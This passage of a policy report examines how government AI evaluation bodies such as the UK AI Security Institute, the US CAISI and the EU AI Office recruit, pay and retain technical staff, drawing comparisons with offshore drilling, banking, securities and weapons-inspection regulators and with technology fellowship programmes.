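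A threefold salary gap still matters in an expensive city. According to IT之家, the average rent for a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco has reached $4,400 a month. That is 43% of CAISI's lowest 2026 salary before tax, and 27% of its highest. A CAISI evaluator there can live reasonably well, but may struggle to buy a home when competing with AI company staff who can use money from selling their shares.

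### How much pay explains

None of the three bodies appears to publish how many people apply for each evaluator job, how many turn down offers, or what those who resign go on to earn. The available evidence comes mostly from journalists and job adverts.

The EU AI Office's hiring difficulties are the best documented. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reported that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser job had closed the previous December. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits have to be EU citizens, there is informal pressure to balance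 nationalities, and many European AI specialists would rather live in London or Paris than Brussels.

AISI competes with most of the same employers for staff as the AI Office but has grown faster. It had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and more than 100 by the following summer. Its higher salaries for senior people must help, but it can also hire from almost any country and was set up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. Since the two bodies offer junior recruits from abroad about the same take-home pay, the AI Office's slow hiring and citizenship rule probably explain its trouble recruiting at that level better than pay does. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, but Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit, and Simon Möller joined it from Google.

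These moves, like Geoffrey Irving's from Google DeepMind to AISI, show that some capable people will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere. People who considered government but decided they couldn't afford it are much harder to find out about, because they don't appear in any staff list. A unit could learn a lot by asking everyone who refuses an offer what job they took instead and how much it paid.

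AISI had no technical jobs open in November 2026. This suggests it wasn't desperately short of applicants, although it may have been between rounds of hiring or short of money for new posts.

CAISI advertised its Frontier Assessment jobs under a rule for occupations in which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates". The shortage may be partly due to pay, but CAISI has other drawbacks for researchers. ABC News reported that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so an evaluator who can't publish gives up some future earnings as well as current ones. AISI lists the opportunity to publish among its benefits. Higher salaries at CAISI would make up for some of this, but letting staff publish would cost much less.

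The value of company shares may also help governments a little. Many people have now sold several million dollars' worth and can afford to work for a government salary. But a unit that depended on them would recruit mainly former company staff and would have to deal with any shares they still held.

### What happened when other regulators raised pay

Offshore drilling is a close parallel, because the regulator needed petroleum engineers whom oil companies also wanted. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The federal regulator then had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. After the spill, the government broke up the agency and tried to hire many more technical staff. For 2012, Congress let the Interior Department raise minimum pay for geologists, geophysicists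 and petroleum engineers in the Gulf by up to 25%.

GAO, the congressional audit office, looked at the results in 2014 and found that the department still had trouble hiring and keeping these specialists. Officials blamed slow hiring and pay that was low compared with industry. The department generally took more than 120 days to hire petroleum engineers and inspectors, against a federal target of 80. At its onshore bureau, more than 20% of petroleum engineers left in the 2012 financial year, over twice the federal average.

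When GAO reviewed the subject again in 2016, the department had used special pay rates and other incentives and had filled some of the jobs, but it hadn't evaluated how much the extra money had helped. That would have been difficult, because the price of oil more than halved between mid-2014 and early 2015 and oil companies laid off large numbers of staff. A petroleum engineer who stayed in government in 2015 might have done so because of the pay rise or because other jobs were scarce.

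The offshore figures therefore can't show how much a 25% rise reduces turnover. They suggest that a government should record its vacancies, refused offers and resignations before it raises pay, and keep some comparable jobs on the old rates for a while. Otherwise it may pay the higher rates for years without finding out whether they help.

Bank regulators have had much more freedom over pay. In 1989, during a crisis in which more than a thousand American savings institutions failed, Congress exempted the main federal banking agencies from the general pay scale. It told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's, partly so that they wouldn't poach each other's staff. These agencies get most of their money from the institutions they oversee, through fees or insurance premiums, so higher salaries don't compete with other spending in the federal budget. Because the exemption came during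 the crisis, any change in turnover at the time would be hard to attribute to pay.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has clearer figures. More than 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, left between 1998 and 2000. In 2000 turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners was 15%, more than twice the rate for comparable government jobs, according to GAO. In January 2002 Congress gave the SEC a similar exemption, allowing it to match the banking agencies' pay.

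Turnover had already dropped to 9% in 2001, before the SEC could pay anyone more, so any later improvement can't simply be credited to the new pay scale. The technology boom had ended and Wall Street was hiring fewer people, which probably explains most of the early fall, though some staff may have stayed because they expected the pay rise. Both the SEC and the offshore regulator found it easier to keep staff when industry was doing badly, but AI companies are currently hiring at very high salaries.

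Higher pay has not guaranteed full staffing at the banking agencies either. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has been outside the general pay scale since 1989, was one of the supervisors of Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed in March 2023. In its own review, the FDIC reported that since 2020 an average of 40% of the posts for supervising large banks in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. The shortage affected the quality and timing of its examinations. The FDIC might have had more vacancies on ordinary federal pay, but a better national pay scale was not enough to fill its posts in the city with the most competition from banks. CAISI would face the same difficulty in San Francisco.

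### Whether governments should try to match company pay

At their present size, government evaluation units could not match OpenAI's average pay, including shares, within their budgets. Paying £2.3 million each to AISI's 100 or so technical staff would cost around £230 million a year, nearly four times the institute's annual budget of roughly £60 million. CAISI's $10 million would cover three people at that rate and leave little for computers. Matching only OpenAI's average salary, without the shares, would still cost more than AISI's budget.

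A 25% rise like the one for offshore engineers would be affordable but might not change many decisions. It would take CAISI's pay ceiling from $197,200 to $246,500, still well below the lowest salary in Anthropic's 2025 adverts. Someone choosing mainly on money would still choose the company. The rise would matter more to people who already want to work in government but may not be able to afford it, for example because they have children or a mortgage. These are the people a government has the best chance of keeping, but nobody knows how many there are.

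The case for paying a few people much more is stronger. Only some of the work requires experience of frontier training, so a unit might need only a handful of people who have it, and they could teach their colleagues. If AISI paid ten such people £300,000 instead of £145,000, the extra salaries would cost £1.55 million a year, or about 2.5% of its budget. That salary would still be far below what a senior researcher can earn with shares, so it would work only for people willing to take a large pay cut, though a smaller one than at £145,000.

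Higher pay for a few people would create resentment among others. An AISI researcher at level 7 already earns nearly twice the base salary for that level, while many of the institute's policy staff, who turn test results into advice for ministers, get no technical allowance. A biologist who understands how someone might make a dangerous virus could be as important to an evaluation as a machine learning engineer, but has fewer offers from AI companies and so less bargaining power. A government that set pay purely by outside offers would also tell its biologists that it values them less, and might lose them.

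Governments accept pay differences like this in other professions, and the alternative is an equally paid team that can't do part of its job. But the unit should be able to explain who gets the extra money and why. It could tie the allowance to specific skills it tests for, such as finding hidden abilities in a model, and offer it to anyone who passes. An evaluator who had never worked at an AI company could then earn as much as a former employee of one. Tying the allowance to an applicant's last salary would favor people from AI companies and give evaluators a reason to spend a few years at one first.

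Special pay should also not depend on how quickly evaluators finish a test, because that would encourage them to stop looking too early. Nor should it depend on how many dangerous capabilities they find, because companies could then dismiss every finding more easily.

In the United States, CAISI would need new powers to do any of this. The America First Policy Institute suggests a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme, modelled on one at the Pentagon, that would let an agency hire up to 20 people outside the normal pay range. Congress could instead give CAISI a pay scale like the banking regulators', but copying the way they raise money would be harder. A fee on a handful of AI companies would make CAISI financially dependent on the firms it tests, and could give them a reason to stop taking part while testing is voluntary.

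New pay powers would not be enough by themselves. The NRC has hardly used the ones it gained in 2024, and paying five experts $400,000 each would take a fifth of CAISI's budget.

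## Hiring routes, contract length and why evaluators leave

A government that takes too long to make an offer can lose candidates who would have accepted its salary. *Government as an Employer of AI Talent* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises an invitation-only discussion of the problem in the United States, held in August 2024. One participant said that plenty of technologists want to work for the government but many drop out because hiring takes so long, and many of the others agreed. The speakers were anonymous and were talking about AI staff in general, but the AI Office also lost candidates who took other jobs while they waited.

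AISI, CAISI and the AI Office can each bypass part of the ordinary civil service procedure to hire people quickly. Most of these jobs are temporary, so the units may not keep the people they hire for long.

### Three faster routes

British civil servants normally get their jobs on merit, after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what happened when AISI asked for help in 2024. The people AISI wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The solution, called a "Class Approval", worked like this:

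1. AISI's parent department made a business case. The team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and it needed specialist skills that nobody could find elsewhere in government.
2. The Commission set conditions on the types of role and the way AISI would recruit, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. AISI hired a small number of people within those conditions.
4. AISI reported on its hiring, and the Commission checked that it had met the conditions.
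5. The Commission then raised the department's allowance for exceptions, and it has since extended the method to other organisations.

Most of the time saving comes from the third step. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), exceptions for the most senior posts usually need the Commission's approval beforehand. A class approval covers several appointments at once, and a department can get it before it knows who the candidates will be. AISI can therefore make an offer to a strong candidate while they are still available.

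The Commission's account contains no figures for how much time AISI saved or how many people it hired this way. Owen (2025), in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, reports that the Commission considered 442 exceptions of all kinds between January and November 2025, including 176 for senior posts, but does not give a separate figure for AISI. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at senior levels, which gives outsiders some check on them. The main risk is that, without open competition, managers will hire people they already know, which in a field this small could mean former colleagues from the same two or three AI companies. Interviews test whether a candidate is good enough, but they can't show whether an open competition would have attracted someone better.

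CAISI uses direct-hire authority, which US agencies can get for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Normally, a federal agency rates and ranks applicants and gives preference to military veterans. Under direct hire, the agency still advertises the job, but it sends everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager, who can choose any of them. CAISI can also fill more posts from the same advert.

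The minimum requirements don't include experience at an AI company. For the lower of the two advertised bands, a candidate needs a year of relevant experience in machine learning or software, and unpaid work counts. Someone who had helped to train an open model as a volunteer could qualify. Degrees don't count, so someone who had just finished a PhD would have to rely on the research they did for it. Candidates must also show experience of "customer service", which is a standard federal requirement for IT jobs.

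The AI Office's procedure has more stages. For the jobs it expects to fill in 2027, candidates had to register in the EU's general recruitment database and send a separate form by 8 September 2026. The European Commission keeps the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. It may then invite the best matches to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both, and it can still decide not to hire anyone. Candidates also need a working knowledge of two EU languages.

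An existing list of candidates could save time once a vacancy opens. But a candidate who met the September deadline might wait more than a year for an interview, and a researcher with an offer from an AI company is unlikely to wait that long. The Commission has also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the hiring if the budget falls short.

### How long the jobs last

| Employer and route | First appointment | Limit |
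|---|---|---|
| AISI, by exception | Fixed term | Normally two years under the general rules for temporary exceptions |
| CAISI, direct hire | Possible one-year trial period | May be extended up to four years without another competition |
| AI Office, contract staff | One year | Six years in total |

The Commission says that exceptions give departments specialist skills "for a fixed period", but does not say how long AISI's appointments last. AISI could keep someone beyond the limit with further approval, or if that person wins an open competition.

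CAISI's trial period is stricter than an ordinary probation. The employee loses the job at the end unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own needs as well as the employee's performance. An evaluator who reports an unwelcome finding in their eleventh month would have reason to worry about losing the job, even if nobody intended to punish them.

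The AI Office also has to decide after a year whether to renew a contract, so both employers may have to judge evaluators who are still learning the job.

### How many of the staff are trained

Suppose that every evaluator takes *t* years to become fully useful and stays for *S* years. If people join at evenly spaced times, a fraction *t*/*S* of the staff are still learning at any moment, so

trained share = 1 − *t*/*S*

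None of the three bodies appears to have published an estimate of *t*. The NRC gives most new nuclear inspectors two years to qualify, and someone who already works in machine learning might need less, so 1.5 years is a reasonable illustration. The table shows how much the result depends on *t*.

| Length of stay | *t* = 0.5 years | *t* = 1 year | *t* = 1.5 years | *t* = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
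| 2 years | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 years | 88% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 6 years | 92% | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| 7 years | 93% | 86% | 79% | 71% |

If *t* is 1.5 years and evaluators stay for two years, the unit has three learners for every trained evaluator. Each person is fully useful for only six months and will probably spend part of that time looking for their next job. Extending stays from two years to four raises the trained share by 37.5 percentage points, but extending them from four to seven adds only 16. A unit should therefore worry more about people leaving after two years than about a contract limit of six or seven.

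The model assumes that the unit stays the same size, fills every vacancy immediately and keeps each evaluator for exactly the same length of time. It also assumes that trainees contribute nothing until they are fully trained, which understates their work. If their contribution instead rises steadily from zero during training, the unit works at 62.5% of full capacity with two-year stays and 89% with seven-year stays.

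Other assumptions make short stays look better than they are. If each post stays empty for six months between evaluators, the trained share falls from 25% to 20% for two-year stays and from 79% to 73% for seven-year stays. If each learner takes up a fifth of a trained evaluator's time, two-year stays leave only 10% of the unit's capacity for skilled work, while seven-year stays leave 74%.

The assumption most likely to fail in AI is that people stay useful once trained. If an evaluator's knowledge of training methods goes out of date after five years in government, they would be fully useful only from the middle of their second year to the end of their fifth. With seven-year stays, only half the staff would be both trained and up to date, a smaller share than with four-year stays. Longer contracts therefore help much less unless the unit keeps retraining people.

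The model also gives a rough estimate of how much longer recruits must stay if a unit hires no former company staff. An engineer from an AI company who needs six months to settle in and stays for two years gives the unit a trained share of 75%. A recruit from elsewhere who needs 18 months gives it the same share by staying for six years. Keeping people longer can therefore replace much of the experience that a unit would otherwise hire from companies, as long as recruits can learn the skill in government. That assumption is reasonable for elicitation but doubtful for reinforcement learning at frontier scale.

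### Seven-year limits for weapons inspectors

For decades, two international inspectorates have limited how long they employ staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical weapons stores and chemical plants, normally employs people for no more than seven years. The IAEA has a similar limit for most of its professional staff, and its founding statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum.

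The limits are meant to prevent a permanent bureaucracy and keep bringing in people with recent technical experience. They also let member countries share the posts more widely. Protecting inspectors from the influence of the chemical or nuclear industry was at most a secondary purpose.

The drawback was that the OPCW lost experienced people on a fixed timetable. Many of its first inspectors joined soon after it opened in 1997, so a strict seven-year limit would have removed them at about the same time. In 2003 its member states spread out the departures by setting an average turnover of one-seventh of the affected staff each year. They later allowed the agency to keep some staff beyond seven years and to rehire former inspectors. These exceptions were useful after Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, because the OPCW suddenly needed people who had handled such weapons.

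The IAEA also makes exceptions and gives some staff longer contracts. In 2005, GAO warned that about half of the IAEA's senior inspectors and safeguards managers were due to retire within five years. These retirements would have been a problem even without a limit on service, but the limit left fewer experienced people to replace the retirees.

Under the model's assumptions, a seven-year limit still leaves an inspectorate with 79% of its staff trained. The greater danger, which an average doesn't show, is losing the only two or three people who know a subject. An AI unit is much smaller, so it should be able to make exceptions to a time limit from the start and should keep in touch with former staff who could return for a few months. Rehiring would work less well than at the OPCW, though, because knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than knowledge of old chemical weapons.

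A limit also forces every evaluator to find another job. An IAEA inspector can often return to a national laboratory or ministry, but an AI evaluator's best-paid offers will probably come from the companies they have been testing.

### Departures from AISI

AISI and CAISI both date from 2023, so none of their evaluators can have worked there for four years. For now, evaluators are resigning well before any seven-year limit would apply. AISI doesn't appear to publish turnover figures, so the evidence is limited to a few people whose moves are public.

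The best known is Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, who officially started at AISI in April 2024 and announced in 2026 that he was leaving. In *Reflections on AISI* he gives family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco area, where he will start a non-profit for alignment research. He calls AISI his favourite job to date and plans to continue as an adviser. Better pay or a longer contract would probably not have kept him in London, but AISI might have kept him as an employee if it had had an office in San Francisco, as CAISI does.

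Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at AISI, also went to a non-profit. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that he now runs programmes and mentors safety researchers at the US-based Constellation Institute. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved to the AI Office. None of the three went to an AI company, but this is a poor sample because people who start non-profits tend to announce it, while an engineer who joins OpenAI may only update a website.

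The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages and that some describe the work as a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests they never planned to stay long. Short stays do less harm if people arrive with the right experience, but the unit then needs a steady supply of similar people, most of whom will come from AI companies.

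The work itself may also lead evaluators to leave. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026) summarises a September Financial Times story reporting that several AISI employees had taken leave or received counselling because of mental health problems. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to intense testing before each new model's release, and to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. The report doesn't give an exact number, so we can't tell whether these problems are more common at AISI than at other demanding workplaces. But companies decide when to release their models, and a small team can't easily spread out the work when several releases come close together. Hiring a few more evaluators than an average month requires would help, and would also protect the time senior staff need for teaching.

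AISI could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing each year how many technical staff left, how long they had served, and how many went to companies whose models AISI tests. With about 100 technical staff, it could do this without identifying anyone.

### Departures from CAISI

CAISI has lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

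Accounts differ on what happened to Burns. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the department picked Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the government asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his departure to his ties to Anthropic and says he lasted four days.

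Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary (now Secretary of War) Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The accounts disagree about whether Burns had taken up the job. The reasons they give are easier to reconcile, because "a different direction" could well mean someone who had not worked at Anthropic. But the later reports may all rely on the Post, so they add little independent evidence.

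If the Post is right, a former Anthropic employee lost a government job because of the government's dispute with the company. That is a crude way to limit the revolving door, since conflict-of-interest rules would normally only keep such a person away from decisions about Anthropic. It also gives other researchers a reason not to apply, because they can't predict which company will be out of favour next year.

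Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, although the department's statement in April had simply called him the centre's next director. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that there still wasn't one.

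By then the centre's place in government was also uncertain. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

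The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former officials, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and an evaluator might welcome a bigger budget but still leave if someone began rewriting their results.

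The Associated Press reports other departures from the centre but doesn't say how many evaluators left or why. The leadership changes are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of resignations.

### What persuades evaluators to stay

One reason to leave is a lack of promotion prospects. Participants in a discussion described by Hague and colleagues said that agencies sometimes hire technical people into high grades to offer them more money. This narrows the initial pay gap but can leave recruits stuck at the same grade for years. CAISI has a similar problem because its top band requires experience leading technical teams and projects. An excellent evaluator who would rather read failed runs than manage people may not qualify, and the promotion adds little pay.

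A separate senior grade for technical work would let evaluators be promoted without becoming managers and doing less of the work they are best at. To reach it, an evaluator might have to find hidden abilities in test models and train junior colleagues to do the same. This would reward the people whose departure would harm the unit most.

Some participants suggested letting staff rotate through private companies while keeping their government jobs and security clearances. This would refresh their skills, but rotating through AI companies would bring back the conflicts of interest that a government might be trying to avoid. Participants also suggested more training, which doesn't have this drawback. The AI Security Institute offers five days of learning leave, an annual stipend and money for conferences. Five days would be enough to attend a conference but not to learn how to run a new kind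 of model training. Spending a few months on an open project such as Marin or Apertus every third year would probably do more to keep an evaluator's knowledge current.

Research freedom seems to be one of AISI's strongest attractions. AISI offers researchers access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power and the chance to follow an idea without pressure to make a product. Irving thought that some of AISI's work was good simply because it was an independent research organisation full of talented people. But according to The New York Times, AISI keeps much of its research private, and its researchers aren't told how companies train the leading models. A researcher mainly interested in model training may eventually leave for a company just to see how it works.

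CAISI no longer offers researchers the chance to publish, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A government has good reasons to withhold a working attack on a model's safeguards, but it could publish the statistical methods behind a test, or release results after the company has fixed the flaw. Evaluators could then build a reputation without weakening the tests, although a reputation would also make it easier for them to leave.

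The mission clearly attracts people, and evaluators can see their work have an effect sooner than most researchers do. Xander Davies, who leads a team at AISI that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco. He told the New York Times that companies fix the problems his team reports. Irving was asked within days of arriving to check the technical wording of a set of international safety commitments for AI companies.

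Mission is a less reliable reason to stay in government, because non-profits can offer it too. Irving and Wallich both left government but kept working on AI safety. Only a government can offer influence over its own decisions and, for some work, access to classified information, and evaluators lose that influence if ministers ignore their results. One participant in the American discussion complained that government "wears down ideas". Irving was more positive, and found that friction at AISI had fallen over time and that good results had earned the institute more freedom, although he was also trying to recruit his own successor.

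AISI has had upheavals too. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, broke up its parent department in July 2026. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that responsibility for AISI passed to a new AI Taskforce that answers directly to him, and the government's website now lists AISI under the Cabinet Office. In May it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

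Some of the AI Security Institute's senior people stayed through the change. Jade Leung, formerly its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An evaluator can probably tolerate being moved to a new department if their manager, research and access to models stay the same. At CAISI, the leadership, the reporting line and the right to publish all changed or came into doubt within about seven months.

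The bill in Congress to establish CAISI in law would make the centre harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself stop an administration from replacing its director or blocking its reports. Evaluators would have more security if the law also set a fixed term for the director and a deadline for publishing results, with exceptions for material that could help an attacker. Neither provision would cost much, and both would give candidates a clearer idea of the job they were accepting than anyone who joined CAISI in April could have had.

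## Fellowships and public-interest technologist programmes

Fellowships are meant for engineers and scientists who want to work in government for a year or two without making a career of it. They are part of a wider effort to produce "public-interest technologists", a term modelled on public-interest lawyers. It means people who use technical skills for the public's benefit, usually in government or a non-profit. The term covers an engineer who builds a benefits website or an adviser who explains encryption to a senator, and it would also cover an AI evaluator.

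*Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) argues that governments have to understand the technology they buy, and that it changes so fast that they need a way to bring in people from outside. The same applies to testing AI models. If evaluators' knowledge of how models are trained goes out of date within a few years, a steady supply of fellows could help keep a unit current. But that depends on what the fellows know when they arrive and what they leave behind.

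### How four fellowships work

In the main American programmes, an outside organisation chooses and pays the fellows, and a government office directs their work. One example is the Horizon Fellowship, which began in 2022 and doesn't require applicants to have policy experience. According to Rutgers University, successful applicants take ten weeks of part-time remote training focused on policy. They then look for a placement in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, and Opportunity Desk (2025) reports that most get several offers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that runs the programme, pays their salary and benefits, while the host supervises all their work.

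TechCongress places technologists only in Congress, while the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists and engineers in all three branches of government. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the hosts for 2026–27.

The UK's No. 10 Innovation Fellowship is different because the government runs it. The prime minister's data science team selects the fellows, and the government pays most of them directly. Candidates take a technical test of about four hours, present some of their own code for review and face a final panel. The government expects the process to take two to three weeks. This process is much faster than the AI Office's and tests technical ability better than a multiple-choice test does.

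| Programme | Fellows | Annual pay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 35 in 2026, after more than 80 since 2022 | $113,000 in 2026 ($75,000 for juniors); $78,000 to over $190,000 in 2027 | Up to two years |
| TechCongress | 15 in the early 2026 cohort, nearly 140 since 2015 | $96,720, or $73,500 for early-career fellows | Ten months for early-career fellows |
| AAAS | About 4,000, including alumni | $99,000–$129,000 | One year |
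| No. 10 | 14 since launch | £85,000–£150,000 | Usually 12 months, sometimes six |

The Horizon cohort sizes come from a job advert by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The TechCongress figures come from TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* and *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, and from Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The AAAS stipends come from a third-party listing, Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*. The No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Meet Our Fellows* gives an undated count of No. 10 fellows.

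Pay is less of an obstacle for these programmes than it might seem. Horizon's standard stipend for 2026 was slightly below CAISI's lowest salary, but the top of its 2027 range is close to CAISI's highest. The top of the No. 10 range is slightly above the highest salary AISI advertises.

Placement length is a bigger problem for evaluation. Under the trained-share model, a fellow who needs a year to learn the job contributes almost nothing in a one-year placement. A two-year fellowship is long enough to be useful, but a shorter one suits only people who can already do most of the work.

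None of the four programmes promises a permanent job. The No. 10 fellowship doesn't automatically lead to one, although No. 10 hopes fellows will apply for senior posts. An evaluation unit that wanted to keep a good fellow would therefore have to recruit them from scratch, probably while an AI company was making its own offer. AISI's class approval or CAISI's direct-hire authority could speed up the hiring if the unit began the process months before the fellowship ended.

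### What fellows do afterwards

Over 90% of Horizon alumni have stayed in policy or public service, according to its call for 2027 applicants, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In an assessment for donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge put the share at 100% for the earliest alumni but thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers.

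By mid-2025, TechCongress had placed 123 fellows, of whom 30 (24%) had become full-time congressional staff. This share isn't directly comparable with Horizon's much higher figure, which counts fellows who stayed anywhere in policy, including at federal agencies and think tanks. It isn't clear whether Horizon would also count a job on an AI company's policy team.

Neither number measures how much the fellowship changed what people did. Someone who applies to spend two years in Washington on a stipend already wants to work in policy, and the programme then picks the most promising applicants, so many fellows might have found a similar job anyway. The natural comparison is with finalists who narrowly missed out, but none of the four programmes appears to have published that comparison.

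Even with that comparison, small cohorts would make the answer uncertain. Suppose that 90% of 35 fellows stay in policy, against 80% of 35 people who narrowly missed out. The fellowship seems to have added 10 percentage points. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/35 + 0.8 × 0.2/35) ≈ 0.17

or about 17 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Horizon would need to compare nearly everyone it has ever placed, about 115 people, with the same number of near misses before a 10-point difference stood out from chance.

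Public funders have begun to study their own schemes. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, published an evaluation of the policy fellowships it launched in 2023 (UKRI, 2026), after an earlier evaluation of its 2021 round.

The only evidence on whether No. 10 fellows stay is a statement by Eoin Mulgrew, the official who leads the programme. In Government Transformation's *Transforming government through innovation*, he describes the fellowship as a tour of duty before people go back to their companies or research, and adds that most end up staying. With 14 fellows, "most" could mean as few as eight.

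An evaluation unit needs a narrower measure than any of these, namely how many former fellows are still testing models for a government two years later. A former fellow who writes about AI at a think tank may be doing valuable work, but the unit has lost an evaluator.

### Advising on models and testing them

Most of these fellows do advisory work. All 15 in the TechCongress cohort went to congressional offices. America's Future (2026) describes their work there as including writing legislation, organising hearings and educating members. Horizon trains technical people in policy, but an evaluation unit is short of technical expertise. AAAS places fellows at NIST and could in principle place one with CAISI, but NIST is a very large agency and most of it has nothing to do with frontier models. None of the programmes appears to publish how many of its fellows test models.

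The clearest example of a fellow who evaluated AI systems comes from the UK. In No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Testimonials*, Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, writes that a fellow on its cyber team led the institute's work on what Ilott calls the world's first pre-deployment test of a frontier AI system. The fellow went on to lead a project on spearphishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular victim) and added several university-level hacking tasks to AISI's collection of tests.

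This was a good use of a fellow because the tasks stayed at AISI whatever the fellow did next, and colleagues could learn from how they were built. Mulgrew says a fellow who played a leading role in that first test spent only half their time on it and the other half on a health project. But this was in AISI's earliest days, when nobody had done such a test before, and a newcomer today would have much more to learn. The roles now listed in No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Who are we looking for?* are for data analysts, cloud engineers and people who build AI applications, with no mention of evaluating models.

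Advisers still help evaluators, because they help legislators decide how much money a testing centre gets and whether it must publish its results. They may also be the only people in a legislator's office who can read an evaluation report critically. But a government can't count them as testers. If it wants fellows who test models, it will probably have to design a programme for that, with two-year terms, a practical exam in elicitation, and training in how models are built instead of how Congress works.

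### The American technologist units after 2025

The United States had already tried moving technologists from temporary posts into permanent teams. The White House created the US Digital Service in 2014, after the failed launch of the HealthCare.gov insurance website. That year the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the government, also set up a team, 18F, to build software for other agencies. According to Eaves and Hartley, 18F was created partly because members of an earlier scheme, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, had found the work worthwhile and did not want to leave.

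In January 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US Digital Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. About 40 of the original staff lost their jobs in February, and later that month another 21, about a third of those who remained, resigned together. Fortune (2025) reports that they included Anne Marshall, the director of data science and engineering, who had spent 13 years at Amazon and didn't believe DOGE could continue the service's work.

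The GSA closed 18F on 1 March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reports about 85 dismissal notices, while other outlets gave figures between 70 and 100. The dismissal email, sent at 1:01 a.m., called the team "non-critical". Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reports that the email also said the order came explicitly from the top of the administration and the agency.

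Less is known about the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, which was modelled on the US Digital Service. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) describes a plan to hire 50 people to help the department use AI. The department doesn't appear to have published how many people are in the corps now.

These teams were a small part of a much larger loss. Defense One (2026) reports that about 20,000 technology workers left the federal government in 2025, of whom only about 450 were laid off. The rest retired, resigned or took a buyout, but many say they did not leave voluntarily and describe toxic workplaces or threats of dismissal. Legal protection from layoffs would therefore have saved few of these jobs. Evaluators with secure contracts can still leave when the work becomes unbearable, and they can usually find another job faster than most civil servants.

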